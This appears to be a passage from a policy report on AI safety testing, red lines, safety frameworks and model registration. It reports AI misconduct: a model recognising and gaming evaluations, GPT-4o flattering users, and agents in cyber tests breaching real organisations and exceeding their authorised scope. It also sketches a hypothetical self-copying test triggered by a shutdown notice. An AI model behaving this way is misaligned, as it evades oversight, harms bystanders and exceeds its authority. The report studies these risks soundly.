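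Other measures suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Those with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance.

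Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that laboratory work depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. So the trial measured how much help untrained people got from the models after a four-hour introduction, which may be much less than the models could have given.

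This is fairly good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. It is weak evidence about what a determined user could do with a 2026 model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. By contrast, Casper and Mindermann cite research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on written tests of the ability to help develop virology protocols.

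Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. That is a sensible response to tests that give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. If a model's failure on a test proves little, a developer that waits for proof of danger will often wait too long. The drawback is that tests that can rarely rule anything out lose much of their influence on the decision, because the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result.

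### What the tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect that its model GPT-4o flattered users excessively. Casper and Mindermann write that the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Better elicitation of cyber or biology skills would not have helped, because excessive flattery is a tendency that a list of catastrophic abilities is unlikely to include. The closest of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list is persuasion and manipulation, but that concerns a model talking people into things, whereas GPT-4o agreed with what users already believed.

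Testers can only look for harms that someone has thought of, and users sometimes notice other harms first. Posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT discussion forum nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on these problems, according to research that Casper and Mindermann cite. They recommend fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release, along with gradual rollouts that resemble clinical trials.

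Tests can fail in a different way because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a capability test, this awareness matters only if the model deliberately underperforms, and a success still proves that it has the ability. In an alignment test, the model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

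Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested Claude 4.6 for Anthropic. The model's output frequently mentioned that it might be in a test. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. Apollo could draw this conclusion because the suspicion appeared in the output. If the same suspicion had gone unstated, the results would probably have looked reassuring.

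Shevlane and colleagues described this possibility in 2023 and pointed out that developers could make it worse. A developer that keeps adjusting its training methods until a model passes may end up selecting one that has learned to behave well only in tests. They suggest keeping some tests private and studying a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Casper and Mindermann want tests that give fewer clues that they are tests, but consider it unclear how reliably future systems could recognise a well-designed test. Bengio and colleagues report that, in the year before February 2026, it became more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

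### Who does the testing

A company that tests its own model wants to release it, so it has a reason to accept a result that shows little danger. But its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace the staff's testing, but they also want outside researchers and independent auditors to test the model.

How much outsiders can find depends on what the developer lets them use. Testers who have only the public product will run into its refusals. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which normally takes the developer's cooperation. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China. One test in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber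 Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) measured whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

Casper and Mindermann say that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure ways of granting it are technically possible, but that developers have been slow to put them in place. Another difficulty is that an auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts has a motive to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of assurance for third-party audits, calls for independent auditors with deep and timely access, and includes an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay.

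In September 2026, the two leading American developers promised to go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop over months, while visiting evaluators might get a finished version a few days before launch. They could also see how the company uses its models internally. Much would depend on the terms, especially whether the evaluators may publish findings the company dislikes and whether the company can remove them.

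### When the tests cause the harm

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers take a model that might be dangerous, remove its refusals and give it an attacker's tools. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a poorly managed test of whether a model can spread by itself could lead to it doing so. In the much milder example they had at the time, testers had used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages, which went to a worker on a freelance platform.

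By 2026, cyber evaluations were causing serious incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published malicious code that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

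In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs the tests. It resumed most of its testing at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

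Making a test safer can make it less realistic. Mathur notes that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This protects bystanders but removes a resource that an attacker would use, so the results give a looser lower bound on what a model can do. The breaches are some of the best evidence that skills measured on ranges carry over to at least some real networks.

Tests can also stop a release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) describes how OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised during internal tests. This is a rare public example of a developer cancelling a major launch because of a test. OpenAI based the decision mainly on the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. It ran the tests itself, so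 outsiders had to trust its judgement.

The pause in the series was short. By 1 December, AISI had published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Engadget contrasted the version AISI tested with public versions that have guardrails against cyberattacks. The Zero Energy runs measured whether the model could take over a network, so they don't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

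### Grades against the six threat models

The grades below are for dangerous-capability evaluations alone, so none of them is "prevents." With the cancelled launch, a test did lead to prevention, but only because OpenAI chose to act on the result.

| Threat model | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Informs | Testers can measure the abilities that an attacker would need |
| Accident | Misses | Accidents come from what a model does badly |
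| Active loss of control | Informs | Testers can measure relevant abilities, but the model may conceal them |
| Gradual loss of control | Misses | The harm depends on what institutions do with the model |
| Runaway AI research | Informs | Testers can measure research ability, if they do so before internal use |
| Concentration of power | Misses | The people who receive the results may be the threat |

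Pre-release testing covers misuse best. Testers can start from a particular attacker and a skill that attacker lacks, as in the hospital example, and a model has no obvious reason of its own to hide that it can write an attack program. Even for misuse, the test results are very uncertain, and a warning has to reach someone willing to delay the release.

Dangerous-capability testing gets a low grade for accidents because developers test reliability separately. A model that fails every question about weapons could still invent a patient's test result. Shevlane and colleagues leave out the risk that a model performs an important task incompetently, and refer readers to existing checks of accuracy and robustness.

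Tests are most likely to mislead when the threat is active loss of control. Casper and Mindermann describe tests of components of this threat, such as whether models can replicate themselves or resist a shutdown, and the results are useful early evidence. However, a model that can escape oversight is probably also better at noticing when it is being tested. The tests are therefore likely to become less reliable just as the threat becomes real, which isn't true of tests for misuse.

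Testers can also measure how well a model does AI research, and Shevlane and colleagues list AI development as a dangerous capability. But testing shortly before public release, as is usual, is too late to guard against runaway research, because the company may already have been using the model to develop its successor for months.

These tests cannot measure gradual loss of control. Shevlane and colleagues exclude structural risks because testing a model reveals less about risks that depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. A ministry might gradually lose control of its regulations by letting AI draft, choose and assess them, even if the model passes every test.

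When the threat is that a model's owner will use it to seize power, the test results go to the person who poses the threat. Testers could measure some of the relevant skills, since Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities includes political strategy, and an embedded evaluator who was free to speak might alert outsiders. But if a model never refused its owner's orders, a test would show that it was capable and obedient, and an owner who wanted to seize power would welcome that result.

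## Risk thresholds and red lines

Thresholds set out in advance what should follow from a test result, which may otherwise have no effect. A working threshold specifies a measurable indicator, a level of that indicator, and an action that must follow once a model reaches that level.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists the EU's AI Act among the regulations that rely on thresholds. The Act contains one of the few complete examples, with an indicator, a level and a required action. The indicator is the amount of computation used to train a general-purpose model, and the level is 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer whose model passes that level must notify the European Commission and test the model for serious risks. Without an indicator, nobody could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, without a level, every developer would pick its own, and without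 an action, crossing it would have no consequences.

A red line is always a prohibition. If a model takes over a simulated company network in one run out of five, a developer's threshold might restrict the model to vetted customers. If the same result were a red line, the developer could not build or release the model, whatever safeguards it offered.

Computation is an easy indicator to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. Nuclear regulators use estimates of risk, such as a target of no more than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, but they can draw on decades of engineering data. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so developers have mostly defined their thresholds by capability. The terms used to discuss thresholds also have no universally accepted definitions, according to the OECD's blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on an expert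 meeting at the Paris summit.

The level also has to be set well below the dangerous level, because tests underestimate what models can do and models improve between tests. The IDAIS scientists discussed "early warning thresholds" for this purpose in Venice. If D is the dangerous level, g is the factor by which better prompting and tools would raise the measured score, t is the number of months between tests, and d is the number of months in which the ability doubles, the warning level should be at most D / (g × 2^(t/d)). Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can finish hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, better prompting would double its score, and its ability doubles every four months. A developer that tests every two months should act once the model can finish 14-hour tasks, and one that tests every six months should act at 7 hours.

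### The versions in the documents

At the first dialogue, near Oxford, the IDAIS scientists recommended red lines that would "mandate immediate termination" of any system that crossed them, including all its copies, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. They specified the response clearly but left it to others to define the lines. Five months later in Beijing, they proposed five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

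| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What a tester would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create an equally able system, without people's explicit approval and help | What counts as approval and help |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | "Unduly" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design them, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | "Substantially" |
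| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "Serious" |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

The red line on deception protects the other four, since none of them can be enforced against a model that deceives its testers. The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them without ever misbehaving, while the one on power seeking concerns only what a system does.

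AI systems may already have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and its models later took over AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. It is arguable whether this shows an ability to cause "serious" losses, and nobody has the authority to decide. The signatories anticipated this problem and asked for methods to put the red lines into operation before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing them. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof.

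By contrast, the companies in Seoul agreed on a detailed procedure but no shared red lines. In the UK government's text, each company promises to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the context of use. It should choose them with input from its home government as appropriate and explain its choice, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Each company can therefore decide what to measure and where to set the limit, but if no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

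Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised less in Seoul. They agreed to identify thresholds but prohibited nothing, although Computer Weekly's headline was *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* (2024). They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). In Paris, experts discussed thresholds, but the governments' statement only noted the earlier voluntary commitments.

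In Shanghai in July 2025, the IDAIS scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Making the red lines verifiable is important because it means a developer's assurance isn't enough. The priorities from the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, seem different. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on models and improving evaluation, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological misuse.

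In the 2026 Singapore text, Casper and Mindermann ask for "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" in biological and chemical security, and for studies of how much models help would-be attackers. If regulators had set the threshold at a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory, the trial by Hong and colleagues could not have shown whether the models exceeded it, because its pooled estimate was compatible with anything from a decrease of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

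### One red line, three tests

Take the Beijing line on autonomous replication. A developer could turn it into at least three tests, each with its own indicator and level.

In a copying test, testers put the model on an isolated network, give it the file with its own parameters and a login for a second machine, and tell it to start a working copy there. The model crosses the red line if it succeeds in at least one of 20 runs.

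In a simulated survival test, the model must take its parameters from protected storage without being given the file or the login. It must also obtain money for computing and keep a copy running for a week while a team tries to shut it down. The model crosses the red line if any copy survives.

A temptation test checks whether a model tries to copy itself without being asked. The model does routine server maintenance with enough access to copy itself, and among the files it finds a note that the company will switch it off on Friday. It crosses the red line if it tries to copy itself in any of 1,000 runs.

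Two imaginary models show how far the results can diverge:

| Model | Copying test | Survival test | Temptation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and obedient | Crosses (18 of 20) | Stays below | Stays below (0 of 1,000) |
| Clumsy and wayward | Stays below (0 of 20) | Stays below | Crosses (3 of 1,000) |

Either developer could truthfully announce that its model had stayed within the red line on replication if it could choose the test. The wording of the Beijing statement doesn't determine which test to use. In the copying test, the testers approve the copying and help with it, so strictly speaking the test doesn't measure what the scientists wanted to prohibit. It would also flag most competent programming agents, since moving a file and starting a program is ordinary work. The temptation test measures what a model tries to do, but the statement is about what it can do. The survival test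 fits the wording best, but it is the most expensive and would be the most dangerous if the simulation failed to contain the model.

The result also depends on things outside the model. If a company publishes the parameters, a copy no longer has to steal them, so a model that was below the line could cross it without changing. A clean score on the temptation test can also miss rare attempts. Finding no attempts in 1,000 runs rules out only rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If customers start a million similar sessions a day, that still allows up to 3,000 attempts daily.

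Experts in a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation gave a median estimate of 2027 for when AI will be able to replicate and spread on the internet by itself, according to CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025).

### The Global Call and the official response

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched the Global Call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief information security officer of Anthropic. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Xue, Hinton, Tegmark and Song also signed, so the Call comes largely from the same circle of scientists as IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus.

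The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and divide them into uses and behaviours. For example, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons covers a use and binds governments, while a ban on systems that can replicate without authorisation covers a behaviour and binds developers. The World Economic Forum (2025) draws the same distinction. Rules about use need much less testing than rules about behaviour, which may be part of why the United States and China were able to agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

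The Call does not endorse any specific red line. Its organisers argue that agreement is within reach because the same six areas, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety, came up "independently" in each workshop they held. But the same campaign convened all the workshops, so some of the agreement probably comes from who was invited and what was on the agenda.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, responded within days, telling the UN that "we totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025). No US official spoke at a side event on red lines that week, although speakers came from Finland, Singapore, India and China's AI safety institute. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as alone in pushing back.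 Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* (2026) reports that he did so again at the Security Council that September. The Call's organisers count Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in Paris, quoted by Axios, that the AI future won't be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

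China has shown more support for red lines in private than in its official documents. Senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the Beijing red lines in 2024, though this did not commit them to anything. The account comes from *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the scientists' statement.

Other governments moved closer to the Call a year later. On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a joint appeal, which leaders of about 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for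 Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). A text from governments finally includes a response to a crossed threshold, though the response is only a meeting. The appeal is not binding and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, so most of the leading developers operate outside the signatories' reach (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

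France then organised its own appeal on 9 November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. Seven weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments were still some way from the enforceable agreement it had asked for.

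### What developers did at their own thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, defines High and Critical capability levels. CeSIA and The Future Society quote its rule for models with Critical cyber abilities, which is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards that meet a critical standard.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began releasing the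 model two days later.

Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The case for this approach is that the danger lies in particular functions, so a company can withhold those and still offer the rest. Seoul followed the same logic, treating risks as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

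OpenAI may have followed its rule, since the rule requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified, and OpenAI did stop some of its work. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. A company under pressure to launch could follow the same steps and reach the same result with much worse safeguards. The organisers of the Global Call want companies to harmonise and strengthen their definitions of critical capabilities, which would remove at least some of this discretion.

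A second objection is that safeguards against misuse, such as restricting users and refusing dangerous requests, may not stop Astra from doing harm that no user requested during a harmless task. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which might have caught some of them.

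Anthropic changed the action that its risk threshold triggers, rather than the threshold itself. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

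The reasoning behind such a condition is familiar from arms races. If one developer stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous model gets built anyway, perhaps by a less careful company, and the developer that stopped loses influence over what happens next. This argument has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure is also worth less than a weaker one it would keep.

If every developer adopts this condition, the pledge to pause stops applying in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. For example, if three developers are within two months of each other and all cross the same dangerous threshold in the same week, none has a significant lead, so none pauses. The condition is also hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks no mitigation can contain, because that promise made no exception for competition.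 The Seoul text does let companies revise their approaches if they publish their reasons.

Critics of voluntary pledges had expected a change like Anthropic's. When the Global Call launched five months earlier, the campaign was already arguing that voluntary pledges would not be enough in the long term, according to The Verge Today. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

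In August 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI also had pauses that month. These pauses followed real break-ins during tests, which suggests that incidents prompt companies to act more reliably than thresholds do. In September, Amodei proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of progress. This fits the new policy, because no company would lose its place in a joint pause.

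### Coverage of the six threats

Thresholds and red lines can earn the grade "prevents", unlike tests alone, because they attach an action to the warning.

| Threat model | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Prevents | A developer can withhold a model or its dangerous functions |
| Accident | Misses | The shared thresholds concern dangerous abilities, and unreliability is a different problem |
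| Active loss of control | Prevents | A developer can stop before a model is able to escape oversight |
| Gradual loss of control | Misses | No single step crosses a line |
| Runaway AI research | Prevents | A developer can halt the next training run |
| Concentration of power | Misses | The lines restrict what AI does by itself |

Thresholds again work best against misuse because a company can remove one function and keep selling the others, as Astra's release shows. Against active loss of control, the threshold has to trigger early, because a model close to the Beijing red line on deception may also be able to hide how close it is.

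The grade for runaway research is generous. A threshold helps only if it applies before a company uses the model internally, and the Beijing red line on self-improvement has a gap. It prohibits improvement without "explicit human approval and assistance". A company whose staff approve every experiment an AI system proposes, without time to read most of them, would comply with this red line while losing control of its research.

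Thresholds would suit accidents well. A hospital could count the test results its AI agent invents per 10,000 patients and suspend the agent above a set number. The indicator, the level and the action are all easy to define, but the thresholds in the shared documents address severe risks such as weapons and loss of control. Thresholds are much harder to set for gradual loss of control. Someone could measure the share of a ministry's decisions that no official reviews, but there is no obvious level at which that share becomes unsafe.

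The Beijing line on power seeking covers AI systems that seek power for themselves, not people who use AI to concentrate power. A head of government could replace reluctant officials with obedient AI systems without crossing any of the five Beijing lines. The Global Call comes closer to addressing concentration of power because its examples include a ban on mass surveillance, but the governments that would have to enforce such a ban are also the most likely to break it.

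## Published safety frameworks and model registration

Outsiders can hold a developer to its thresholds only if they know what the thresholds are and which models the developer has. The public can learn the thresholds from published frameworks, and an authority can learn about the models through registration. The companies in Seoul promised frameworks, and the IDAIS scientists asked for registration. Several jurisdictions have since started to require one or both.

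### What a framework contains

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from 1 January 2027 to developers of the largest models, has one of the most detailed lists of what a developer's safety framework must cover. Its ten subjects include the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and its response to incidents. The developer must also explain how it reviews all this before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must publish the framework on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year.

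Two frameworks can cover the same subject but differ greatly in what they commit the developer to do. On biological weapons, one developer might write that it tests every new model on a fixed set of laboratory-planning tasks, that a score above 60% triggers filters on biology questions, and that a named executive must approve the release. Anyone could later check the published score against that rule. Another developer might promise only to evaluate biological risks and apply appropriate mitigations, which it could claim to have done whatever happened. The Act requires a detailed description, so the second framework might be too vague to comply, but the Act sets no minimum for how strict a threshold must be.

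A framework describes a general procedure, so outsiders also need to know what happened when the developer applied it to a particular model. Under the Act, a large developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. Redaction is reasonable for instructions that would help an attacker, but it would also let a company hide an embarrassing result. The company has to keep the original for five years, and only an investigator who obtained it could tell whether a redaction was justified.

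### From Seoul to twelve frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed days before the Seoul summit in May 2024. There, 16 developers committed to publishing such frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and correctly describe this as an expansion of industry commitments. However, at least four of the original 16 signatories did neither that year. The count also includes revisions, which can weaken a framework. Bengio and colleagues add that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

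In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who inside the company is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so much of the shortfall comes from things that no company does well. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate or specified the capability at which it would pause development.

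Those percentages depend on the choice of criteria. Aviation regulators can ask for numerical risk limits because they have decades of accident records, whereas AI developers would have to guess many of the numbers. Low scores therefore partly reflect an immature science. They are harder to excuse when the criterion is naming a capability at which development stops, because that requires no accident records.

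The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies more broadly, on six areas including frameworks. In its December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+ overall. Both sets of graders are independent of the companies, but less independent of the scientists behind the consensus documents. Max Tegmark, who signed two IDAIS statements, is president of the institute, and Malcolm Murray of the non-profit SaferAI, who co-wrote the study of 12 frameworks, led a chapter of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Both gradings also predate the changes that companies made in 2026, and they cover mostly what companies write, so a developer could get a good mark for a framework that its staff ignore.

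### What the scientists wanted to register

Three of the four IDAIS statements propose registration, each with a different trigger.

| Statement | Wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | "creation, sale or use of models above a certain capability threshold" | Developers, sellers and users, including those with open-source copies |
| Beijing, 2024 | "AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds" | Models, and training runs still in progress |
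| Venice, 2024 | "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires" | Models, with no trigger stated |

The Oxford wording is the broadest. Taken literally, it would require a dental practice to register if it answered patients' emails with a sufficiently capable chatbot. It also relies on capability alone, which testers can measure only once a model exists, so the authority would hear about a dangerous model after the developer had built it.

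The Beijing version fixes this by adding computation, which a developer can calculate in advance. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 50,000 chips, each of which performs 10^15 useful operations per second. Together they perform 5 × 10^19 operations per second and would pass 10^26, the size at which New York's law begins to apply, after 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The company would know this before training began and could register the run months ahead. Computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, as the previous section explained, but it is adequate for a register, which officials only need for identifying the models to examine.

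Some signatories of the Beijing statement would have had to register their own companies' models. According to IDAIS, these signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. In Venice, the scientists included registration among the minimum measures that an international body would ensure states adopt, but left the details to the states. The summary of the Shanghai statement no longer mentions registration.

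### How the New York scheme began

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. This was a week after President Trump signed an executive order meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The final text, signed on 27 March 2026, uses the same size thresholds as California's law. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that New York still added a separate state standard, which conflicts with the administration's push for a single federal law.

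The state then had to set up a new unit of the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, to run the scheme. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT's registration portal opened on 10 November and that large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register. On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, and the unit was still looking for lawyers ten days later, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

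New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires developers to register only their names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. The entry doesn't include a list of models or the size or location of any training run. Developers must renew it every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed and charge them the cost of running the scheme. This spares taxpayers the bill, and because companies can't switch to a friendlier regulator, the office doesn't need their goodwill the way an auditor needs a client's.

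Developers must register only if they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and their corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up with $5 billion from investors, a very large training run and no revenue would not have to register with the state or produce a safety framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released.

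A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The law also forbids large developers from operating a model it covers in New York without a current filing, which would be a much stronger deterrent if the state enforced it. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

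### Registers in China and the EU

China's filing rules are older and have a different purpose. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much computation was used to build its model. Many of the tests concern what a chatbot may say, including about politics. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the names of filed services and had counted 302 by the end of 2024.

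The Chinese system is much more like a licence than New York's, because a provider that fails the assessment cannot lawfully launch its service. But it leaves out the models that worry safety researchers most, because the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could therefore use a very capable model for its own research without filing anything.

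The EU comes closest to what the scientists asked for in Beijing. A developer must notify the European Commission of each model within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 operations. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in little more than two days, so a developer on that scale would normally know before training began.

| Scheme | Trigger | What the authority learns |
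|---|---|---|
| New York | A company with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Who the company is, who owns it and whom to call |
| EU | A model above 10^25 operations | That the model exists or soon will |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Which service is launching, and how it did in a security assessment |

New York's office will learn about models in other ways. Developers must send it summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that these summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A model first used internally on 2 January might not appear in a summary until 30 April.

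### What the laws require companies to publish or audit

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish similar documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers. That seems right in practice, since a company that writes a framework for California can post the same one for New York.

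Companies that sign the EU's code of practice give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so the public may see less. Officials with the full documents can ask better questions than readers of redacted ones, but the public has to trust them to do so.

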